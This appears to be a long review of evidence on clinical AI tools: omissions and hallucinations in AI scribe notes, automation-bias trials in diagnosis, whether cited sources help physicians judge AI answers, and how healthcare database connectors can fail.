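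Error counts for AI-generated notes are also hard to interpret without the same counts for notes written by people. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI scribe notes and in 20% of physicians' notes about the same encounters. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* likewise found errors more often in the model's text, although overall quality was comparable and the errors had little potential for harm. In a larger comparison, reported in HealthDay's *acp lower quality scores seen for ai versus human generated visit notes* (2026), notes from 11 AI scribe tools scored lower than those of 18 human note-takers across five standard primary care cases.

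### What doctors change before they sign

Several teams have compared the model's draft with the note the doctor signed. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared them for 248 notes by 20 emergency doctors in Melbourne. The doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions. They added about eight words for every word they removed, and in at least half of the notes they deleted nothing.

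Akhlaghi and colleagues also found that the added material was in the transcript in 722 of the 872 cases (83%). In those cases, the scribe's software had captured the information but left it out of the draft, and the doctor put it back. So doctors do notice a good many omissions, at least soon after seeing the patient. The doctors dictated some of the encounters, which would have made the missing details easier to remember. The study used a language-model method to match the additions to the transcript, and that method may have made some mistakes. At least one author is affiliated with NexusMD, the company that supplied the scribe.

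In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine, and found that most edits concerned facts. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. One clinician changed a twice-daily dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump" to "500 mg". Changes of wording or tone were much less common.

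Neither study can show what share of errors clinicians catch, because comparing the draft with the signed note doesn't reveal a false statement that appears in both. To measure that share, someone would have to check the draft against the recording, list every error and see which ones remained in the signed note. Guo and colleagues also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their figures exclude drafts that were signed unchanged.

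Not every edit corrects an error. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) separates changes that most clinicians would make from those that reflect one person's preferences. For example, a cardiologist may shorten a social history because she likes short notes. Changes in certainty are harder to classify. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced a scribe's wording, they added hedges more often than they removed them. Guo and colleagues give the example of changing "due to" to "likely due to". Some of these edits probably corrected overconfident claims, while others were probably habit.

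The amount of editing varies widely among doctors. In the UC Davis pilot, individual physicians edited an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the words in a note. They signed 14.9% of the notes unchanged, although Taylor and colleagues had figures for only 960 notes, and the vendor supplied them. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) identified 4 of 207 clinicians who left every section they used nearly as the scribe had drafted it. Doctors may have read the notes they didn't edit, since the UC Davis physicians had no complaint about two-thirds of the drafts they surveyed. But almost every draft needed at least one correction by Fox and colleagues' lenient standard.

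The kind of work explains part of this variation. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians put more effort into corrections when their notes involved complex diagnostic reasoning and faced closer scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers. Some used the AI scribe only for the sections they considered reliable.

More direct evidence that people miss errors comes from NYU Langone Health in New York. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a study of 100 admissions, apparently the hospital-course study in which editors changed less of the model's text than of the physicians'. Residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, edited the drafts. Senior physicians then reviewed the notes and flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that had begun as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted the polished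 text too much, as the hospital's researchers believe. Or the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with, and the residents may have caught the same proportion in both. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an error count from before the editing.

Human review can sometimes remove most errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech-recognition software for doctors' dictation, in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers might catch fewer of an LLM's errors, because those usually come in sentences that make sense, whereas a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense.

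### Why missing information is harder to notice

A reader can look for false statements in a note by checking each line, but to notice a missing fact they must first think of it, from memory or from another document. O´Kane and colleagues give this as the reason that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which examined a summary tool in use across several hospitals, also concludes that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations and is the main problem with such tools. Some of the omissions may have arisen because the tool could take in only a small amount of text, so necessary notes may not have reached it.

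Instructions to reviewers can make omissions even harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' audit, reprints a prompt for an automated reviewer of scribe notes. The prompt's central question is whether each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript would mislead a clinician. A reviewer who takes that question literally has no reason to consider an allergy that the note leaves out. Doctors whose hospital tells them to "check the draft for mistakes" may likewise check only what the draft contains.

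Clinicians are much better at recognising an omission once someone points it out. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that compares a generated summary with the chart and ranks what may be missing. Two clinicians separately reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 hospital-stay summaries. At least one of them judged 141 of the 250 suggestions to be clinically meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. They agreed on at least one omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

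That is far more than the 25 in 100 summaries from the Stanford pilot. The gap is consistent with doctors overlooking many omissions when they read a summary without such a list, but most of it could have other causes, since the two studies used different summaries and models. When only one of the clinicians accepted an omission, two doctors with the same chart would have signed different notes.

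Researchers therefore can't say with much confidence how common omissions are. In the human-reviewed audits that Fox and colleagues compare, omissions make up 54% to 86% of all errors. In their own audit the figure is 23.1%, partly because the models rejected most suspected omissions as unimportant. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That may be fair to the scribe, but a nurse who opens only the medication section could still miss the fact. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a small study from a Japanese hospital, reports the opposite of the usual pattern, with 19 hallucinations and one omission. The tool may have left out very little, or the reviewers may have missed most of its omissions.

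### Whether the reviewer has met the patient

A doctor who signs an AI scribe's draft was present at the consultation, so if the patient spent five minutes describing chest pain, she can reject "the patient denies chest pain" without looking anything up. This makes her a better judge of the note than any outside reviewer, as long as she reads it while she still remembers the visit.

A doctor who remembers the visit may also miss an omission in the note. In Fox and colleagues' audit, one AI scribe repeatedly left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated aloud. One such note gave the advice for gastroenteritis but named no condition. The doctor who made the diagnosis might find that note clear because she already knows what the advice is for, but a colleague reading it a month later would not know. Fox and colleagues did not test whether signing doctors overlook such omissions, so this remains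 a plausible guess.

A doctor usually asks for a chart summary because she hasn't read the chart, and often she hasn't met the patient. Like the reviewers in Mehri and colleagues' study, she can easily miss a false statement that sounds plausible. The doctors in Shemtob and colleagues' study could catch such statements because they had the whole simulated record to check against.

In a handoff, the team that reads the summary has to rely on another team's knowledge of what happened to the patient. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, the model sometimes recorded a medication as given when the referring doctor had said it was under consideration or ready to give. It also put events in the wrong order in 2 of 31 summaries. The referring doctor could correct the medication mistake in seconds, but the receiving team reads the summary.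 These patients were having heart attacks, and a team that believed the summary might not give a drug the patient still needed.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

All the errors so far concern what happened or what the record contains, so in principle someone can check them against a recording or a chart. A chart can also confirm that a patient has a fever and a rash, but it can't confirm a suggested diagnosis of measles. The doctor has to reason about the cause, and the model's suggestion becomes part of that reasoning.

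*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how physicians diagnose cases when AI recommendations are wrong. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in how LLMs work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases, and the other 22 saw the recommendations without those errors.

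According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for up to three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis, and up to three sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the group given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the group given flawed advice and 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

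Those averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups scored equally on those three, the group given flawed advice must have scored about 23 points lower on the other three, or 28 after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still.

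The trial shows that wrong recommendations led to worse answers, even from doctors with recent training who were free to ignore them. It doesn't show how often doctors would encounter such recommendations in practice, since half the cases in one group contained a planted error. It also didn't directly measure whether doctors noticed the errors. A doctor who doubted the advice but couldn't think of anything better would have lost marks just like one who believed it.

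Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that the trial does not isolate automation bias. They argue that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A doctor who hears a confident but mistaken diagnosis from a colleague may also stop looking for other explanations. Both groups in the trial received ChatGPT's advice, and the only planned difference was whether it contained planted errors. The result therefore shows the effect of bad advice compared with good advice, but not whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine.

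The objection is sound, and another comparison group could settle it. Physicians in this group would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe that a colleague had written them. If their scores fell as far as those of the ChatGPT group, the cause would be misinformation in general. Any further drop in the ChatGPT group would come from trust in automation. The trial would also need groups that received correct advice under each label, because doctors might pay more attention to one source than to the other.

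A group with no advice would show whether the flawed advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been alone. The 84.9% in the trial can't show this because it includes whatever help the correct recommendations gave. Physicians working alone might have scored 80%, which would mean the flawed advice did real damage, or 73%, which would mean the flawed group only missed out on the benefit of correct advice. Researchers could learn more by asking each physician for an answer before showing the advice, as Everett and colleagues did with some of their physicians. They could then count how often a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one, which is what relative self-reliance measures.

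*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody received the same suggestions under a colleague's name, so this trial also can't show whether the radiologists trusted AI in particular or would have followed any confident suggestion.

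A doctor may be misled by trust in AI specifically, or by a tendency to follow any confident suggestion. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to a hospital choosing a remedy. A general warning that AI can be wrong addresses only trust in the machine. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, set out to improve on this kind of warning. If any confident suggestion has the same effect, having doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see anyone else's may do more good.

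## Does showing a source help clinicians judge an AI answer?

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial saw ChatGPT's recommendations without any evidence attached. A doctor who doubted one had to rely on her own knowledge or search elsewhere. Many clinical AI assistants now add citations, so doctors can compare the answer with a guideline, a drug label or a note in the chart. A citation could help a doctor catch a wrong answer, or could make that answer look well founded.

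A working link is not enough to show that a source backs an answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. In the rivaroxaban example, the clot-treatment row exists but does not support a dose for atrial fibrillation. One experiment has measured how well physicians judge whether a source supports an answer, and what they decide afterwards.

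### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology assistant called CORA. For each question, CORA searched 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook for relevant passages. A model then checked whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, rewrote the search and repeated it, for up to three rounds. CORA sent the ten best passages to Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Llama chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

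Forty-six physicians from 21 countries took part. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after residency, and three were still residents. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's choice with its cited passages. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that choice, whether or not they agreed with it. Finally, they kept or changed their first answer.

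Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), calculated from the published counts. A physician who copied every answer without reading anything would therefore have scored higher than the average physician who read the passages. On questions like these, accuracy alone would favour blind agreement, so RAIR and RSR are more informative.

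### When the physicians changed their minds

In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched to the right answer in 110 of them:

> RAIR = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them:

> RSR = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's advice was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 decisions, about two-thirds, and abandoned it in the other 17. Physicians also abandoned 6 right answers that CORA had agreed with, so wrong advice cannot explain those 6 of the 23 lost answers. When the first answer was wrong and CORA's advice was right, physicians failed to follow the advice about a third of the time.

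These averages combine two groups of decisions with very different results. Chanda and colleagues split the decisions by whether the physician had rated at least one passage as supporting CORA's answer.

| Situation | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
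| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their own answer when no source passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. When a passage did seem to support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Judging whether a passage supported the AI's answer also helped them accept good advice, which was much more common than bad advice.

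Relying on apparent support is reasonable up to a point, because answers that seem supported are more often right. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when most saw none. But the physicians seem to have relied too heavily on the passages. Across the 219 decisions in the table, they changed their answer 75% of the time when a passage seemed supportive and 25% of the time when none did, while CORA was right in 84% of the first group and 67% of the second. Even without a convincing passage, CORA was more likely than the physicians to be right on these questions, and those who distrusted it missed 33 chances to correct their answers.

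The published percentages imply that physicians saw at least one supportive passage in 81% of the decisions where CORA was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong. Treating these figures as hit and false-alarm rates, as was done for recognising AI text, gives a d′ of about 0.9. Physicians therefore had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by their sources, but half of the wrong answers still looked supported.

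### A passage can be on topic and prove nothing

Suppose a woman who is 20 weeks pregnant has papulopustular rosacea, a skin disease that causes redness and inflamed bumps on the face. An assistant recommends oral doxycycline, an antibiotic, and cites this invented passage:

> Oral doxycycline reduces the number of inflammatory lesions in adults with moderate to severe papulopustular rosacea, usually within several weeks.

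The passage supports the claim that doxycycline works for rosacea. But the recommendation also depends on whether this patient can safely take it, and the passage doesn't mention pregnancy. Doctors generally avoid doxycycline at this stage of pregnancy because it can permanently stain the child's teeth. A physician who first chose a cream and then looks through the passage for "rosacea" and "doxycycline" will find both, and may abandon the cream even though it was the better answer.

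The reader has to think of pregnancy herself, as she would with an omission in a note. Splitting the recommendation into separate claims and looking for each one in the source helps, but this is slow for a doctor with a full clinic.

Chanda and colleagues think grounding miscalibration misled their physicians. This is their term for a pattern in which how well a source seems to support an answer is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct. They argue that an on-topic citation that proves nothing may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

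They also write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. This is true only if the guidelines and textbook agree with the answer key, and most of the questions came from public collections of exam questions. If a key is out of date, a current guideline could support the answer marked wrong, and a physician who switched to that answer would have read the passage correctly. The physicians agreed only moderately or less about individual passages, though they agreed better on whether a question had any supportive passage.

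### How far the CORA result reaches

The most alarming figure, 8 of 23 (35%), comes from very few decisions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, and the interval for the 23 of 25 (92%) runs from 79.2% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

It is harder to say whether supportive passages caused physicians to switch answers. Chanda and colleagues recorded which passages physicians found supportive but did not control how supportive the passages were. A physician who was unsure of her first answer may have found CORA's choice convincing, read the passage generously as a result, and then switched. Her rating would then reflect that she was already persuaded. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and the tempting ones probably have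 more on-topic text written about them. An instruction to judge the passage separately from the answer appeared above every rating, but physicians may not always have managed to do so.

An analyst could partly test this with the published data. Three physicians rated many of the questions, so the analyst could use two physicians' ratings to predict whether the third switched. Those ratings can't reflect the third physician's own doubts, although a tempting wrong answer could sway all three.

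The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. If physicians in such a group had also kept their correct answers in 65% of cases, the citations would have changed which wrong answers physicians accepted but not how many. The answers alone might also have produced the rise in accuracy, so the trial doesn't show that the citations contributed to it.

Some of the gain could also have come from thinking again, since everyone answered each question twice. This effect appears to have been small, because in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician reached the right answer on the second try. That isn't conclusive, since CORA's wrong answer may have reassured some physicians or led others to a second mistake.

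Several features of the test differ from ordinary practice, and they push in different directions:

- Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. A doctor in clinic can ignore the citations altogether.
- Llama highlighted the sentences related to the question or the answer options, without knowing which option CORA had chosen. This helped physicians find the relevant text, but it may also have encouraged them to look for matching topics.
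- The display hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. A respected name might have made physicians more trusting, and an obscure one more careful.
- The questions offered a fixed list of answers, and CORA simply picked one. A chart assistant writes several sentences, any of which may need its own source.
- The test included only questions for which CORA's own check had found enough evidence. That was 45.5% of the original collection, so in everyday use the passages would often be a poorer match.

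The physicians also had to work without colleagues or reference books, and nobody warned them that some of CORA's answers would be wrong. A dermatologist with a real patient could look at the rash or ask a colleague.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately. Researchers would prepare a correct and an incorrect recommendation for each question, then randomly pair each recommendation with a passage that supports it, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Physicians would answer alone first, as they did with CORA, so that the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR for every pairing.

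For safety, the most important comparison would be between wrong recommendations shown with an on-topic passage and the same recommendations shown without one. If physicians kept fewer correct answers when they saw the passage, it must have misled them, because they were randomly assigned to see it. For correct recommendations, researchers could compare passages that prove the answer with passages that only match the topic. If physicians accepted both equally often, they would be responding to the presence of a citation and ignoring what it says. Researchers could use the contradictory passages to check whether physicians read the passages at all.

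It is hard to pair a wrong answer with a passage that really supports it, because the passage must itself be wrong or out of date. Researchers could use superseded guidelines, which doctors do encounter. Another group should reconsider their own answers without seeing a recommendation, to measure the effect of a second look.

The trial would have to be much larger than CORA's. If physicians keep 65% of their correct answers without a passage and 45% with a misleading one, the standard formula gives a requirement of about 95 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only decisions in which the physician starts out right and the recommendation is wrong would count, and CORA produced 48 of those in total. The requirement is higher still if each physician makes several decisions, because those carry less information than the same number made by different people. Researchers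 could collect enough of these decisions by planting more errors, but physicians who notice that half of the advice is bad may become warier than they would be at work.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested part of this question with 308 US adults recruited online. Each participant answered eight difficult general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. A fictional AI assistant gave the right answer half the time. The researchers independently varied whether its answers included a written explanation and whether they included three clickable sources.

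| What came with the answer | Agreed with a correct answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources shown without an explanation made people more likely to accept correct answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Clinical assistants usually supply explanations and sources together, and in that format agreement with wrong answers was 76.9%, almost the same as for answers shown alone.

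The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one to check a wrong answer would probably find information that contradicted it. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. But CORA's physicians often saw passages that appeared to support its mistakes. The two results are compatible if sources help when they clearly contradict a wrong answer and mislead when they only match its topic. Kim and colleagues didn't test misleading sources, but they warn that useless or broken ones might make an answer look more trustworthy.

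### What citations do to trust

A citation might also increase trust even if nobody reads it, because it makes the answer look researched. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For some of the people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real ones with random citations from other people's questions.

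Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones, which implies that random citations still raised it by about 0.1 points.

That small difference doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that citations increased trust even when they were random. Ding and colleagues directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). People who check citations tend to be sceptical already, so this comparison can't show whether random citations increase trust among people who don't check.

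It is also odd that random citations lowered trust, because they usually looked the same as valid ones. Citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over one, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. Chance differences between the groups may have contributed to the drop in trust, especially since the published analysis treated ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten different people.

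*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links made people trust AI answers more and feel more willing to share them, and that it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or made up. The study showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including how often adults need vaccines. But people may not act on an answer they trust, and a survey participant has less at stake in a vaccine schedule than a nurse about to give an injection.

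Physicians may also prefer systems that cite sources. *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, a systematic review, summarises a randomised study by Carl and colleagues in which physicians compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology assistant that retrieves and cites sources. They rated UroBot higher for verifiability (84% against 35%), trusted it more, and rated its recommendations correct more often (73% against 50%). Its greater accuracy could also explain their trust, so the study can't show how much of that trust came from the citations.

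### How often medical citations support the claims

Trusting a citation without reading it is risky because cited sources often don't fully support the claims attached to them. In 2025, Kevin Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, a method that uses an LLM to compare the statements in medical answers with the web pages they cite. At least half of the responses were not fully supported by their sources, according to the summary in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports the same problem in models that retrieved their sources before answering. Zhang and colleagues also describe VERICITE, a 2026 sentence-by-sentence test of medical answers, in which sources fully supported only a minority of the cited claims.

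A citation to a whole web page or guideline chapter is slow to check. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a stricter format, in which the model must attach an exact quotation to every claim so that the reader can verify it immediately. They used an LLM to help write 222 questions, each based on one section from a set of four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections and wrote short answers with quotations.

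The researchers then checked whether each claim had a citation, whether the quoted words appeared in the guideline, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters, and whether the quotation supported every part of the claim. Software did the first two checks. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an LLM, did the third, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two of the paper's authors on a sample of 70 claims.

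| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Same, when told to support every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 8.3% |

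Most of the larger models copied accurately. They rarely chose irrelevant quotations and almost never chose ones that contradicted the claim. Usually the quotation supported part of the claim but left out a detail. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation confirmed the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12 weeks. Other claims made a recommendation firmer or extended advice for one group of patients to everyone. A hurried doctor could easily accept any of these, as she could the doxycycline passage.

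When a detail in a claim is missing from the quotation, the model may still have taken it from the guideline. DeepSeek searched the guideline sections that each model had received and usually found text that supported the missing detail. Counting that text raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. In most of these cases, the model had probably read the evidence but quoted too little of it. A doctor still has to open the guideline to see the rest, and about 15% of the claims lacked full support even with the additional text.

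Part of the shortfall came from the original prompt, which asked for a short quotation. When Zhang and colleagues asked for one that supported every point in the claim, support improved for nearly all the models. Claude also had a harder task because its sentences were longer, although it did worse than GPT-5.4 on short sentences too. The exact percentages also depend on which model judges the support. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge than DeepSeek, found full support for 65.9% of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims, compared with DeepSeek's 79.0%.

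GPT-5.4 made an average of 2.4 claims per answer, so if the claims that weren't fully supported by the quotation were spread evenly, about half of its answers would contain at least one. That is close to the SourceCheckup figure, even though every model in the newer test had the relevant guidelines and was asked only questions those guidelines could answer. These figures don't measure whether the advice was medically right.

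Hospitals can find altered quotations without an LLM, using software that searches the source for the quoted words. This search can't determine whether a genuine quotation proves the claim, which CORA's physicians found difficult to judge.

### How often people open the sources

A source can help people catch a wrong answer only if they read it. In Kim and colleagues' online experiment, participants clicked at least one source in 318 of the 1,232 cases where they could, or 26%. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source and 45 clicked every time. Ding and colleagues recorded a check for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or just under 10%. A check required only moving the mouse over a number to see a web address, so participants may not have read the page even in those cases.

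When the assistant was wrong, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the sources but didn't click. Most of those who clicked still answered incorrectly, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Clicking may account for only part of the 13-point difference, because the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They also spent longer on each question, an average of 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

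People check sources more often when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by the same team, 16 participants explained their reasoning aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 64% of the time. A hospital that tests a new assistant with an observer in the room could overestimate how often its doctors will check sources in routine use.

All these counts come from members of the public answering questions that had no consequences for them. Doctors have more reason to check answers and more knowledge to check them with, but less time. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked the references an LLM supplied and judged how reliable the sources were. One preferred the search assistant Perplexity because it shows its sources. The physicians said these checks gave them a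 sense of security, but checking only that a source is reputable does not show whether it supports the claim.

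## Do clinicians treat a database lookup differently from the model's own words?

Checking a database record seems easier than deciding whether a guideline passage supports an answer, which takes judgement. A diagnosis code either exists or doesn't, and a drug label gives the dose in milligrams. But a clinician who asks an assistant usually reads the model's restatement of the record, which can be wrong even when the record is right. The model can also write a sentence that reads like a lookup result when no lookup took place.

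### How a lookup works and where it can fail

OpenAI's *Using Healthcare Public Data in ChatGPT and Codex* describes an add-on that lets ChatGPT search nine official US sources, including the drug labels on DailyMed, the research index PubMed, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and Medicare's coverage policies. Anthropic offers similar add-ons, called connectors, for its Claude models. In both products the model picks a database, writes the search terms, receives the matching records as text and composes a reply, and any of these steps can go wrong.

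Sometimes the model doesn't search at all. According to Anthropic's *MCP connector*, a guide for software developers, Claude searches a connected service when the user's request fits the service's description, and answers general questions about the service directly. If a clinician asks for the labelled dose of rivaroxaban, the model might not search, because it probably learned the dose in training. A dose from training may come from an old label, yet it reads just like one retrieved from DailyMed. Developers can use Claude's standing instructions to make it search more readily, and ChatGPT users can name the database they want.

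Some checks sound like database lookups but don't consult a database. Every US healthcare provider who bills electronically has a ten-digit identifier, the NPI, whose last digit is calculated from the others. The validation tool described in Anthropic's *Using the NPI Registry Connector in Claude* tests only the number's format and last digit, without contacting the registry, so a made-up number can pass. If the model's reply then calls the number "valid", a reader could easily think the registry lists such a provider.

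When the model does search, its wording may not match the database's. Anthropic's *Using the ICD-10 Connector in Claude* describes a tool that looks for matching text in the descriptions of the codes US hospitals use for diagnoses and procedures. The procedure codes list laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery as "percutaneous endoscopic", so a search for "laparoscopic appendectomy" may find nothing. An empty result is also ambiguous because, as OpenAI explains, the source may have no matching record or may be temporarily unavailable. If the source was unavailable and the model replies "there are no recalls for this drug", it reassures the clinician without evidence.

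Lookups can produce wrong-source errors too. The Medicare database in the *CMS Coverage Connector* guide holds national policies, local policies from regional contractors, and proposed policies that are not yet final. A search that isn't filtered by the patient's state can return a policy that doesn't apply to him. The search returns 20 results per page by default, so the right policy may be on a page that the model never requests. The connector is also limited to Part B, the section of Medicare that pays for doctors' visits and outpatient care. The guide gives the example of imatinib, a cancer tablet that is covered by Part D, the prescription drug plan, but not by Part B. "Part B does not cover imatinib" would be accurate, but a doctor who had asked about Medicare in general might tell the patient to expect the full bill.

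Records go out of date as well. The ICD-10 connector searches a stored copy of the 2026 codes, which apply to patient visits and discharges up to 30 September 2026. That edition added 487 diagnosis codes, deleted 28 and revised 38. If nobody replaces the copy by 1 October, the connector will lack the next edition's new codes and may still accept codes that the next edition deletes.

Even when the model has the right record, it can change the meaning by rewording it. If it writes "below 50 mL/min" where the rivaroxaban label has "50 or below", it changes the dose for a patient at exactly 50.

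The model can also add a conclusion that the record doesn't support. OpenAI lists several limits on what these databases can show. Adverse-event reports in openFDA don't show that a drug caused an event or how often the event occurs. RxNorm, a list of standard drug names, doesn't establish a suitable dose or whether two products are interchangeable. An NPI doesn't establish that a provider has a current licence. However, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to look up an NPI and report whether the provider is "actively licensed". The registry contains state licence numbers, but the providers entered them themselves.

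### What the clinician sees

The software behind an assistant can usually separate a record from the model's words, even if the clinician sees a single paragraph. Anthropic's developer guide describes a format in which the search terms, the database name and the returned record arrive in blocks separate from the model's text. A hospital's developers could show the record unaltered next to the model's sentence, or add a notice when no search took place, but they could also merge everything into one answer.

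Anthropic's *Transform healthcare from insight to action* advertises answers that users can trace to the source. Some connectors also open a live panel or card inside the conversation. The examples in Anthropic's *Use interactive connectors in Claude* are office and design tools such as Slack, Asana and Canva, and none is a clinical database.

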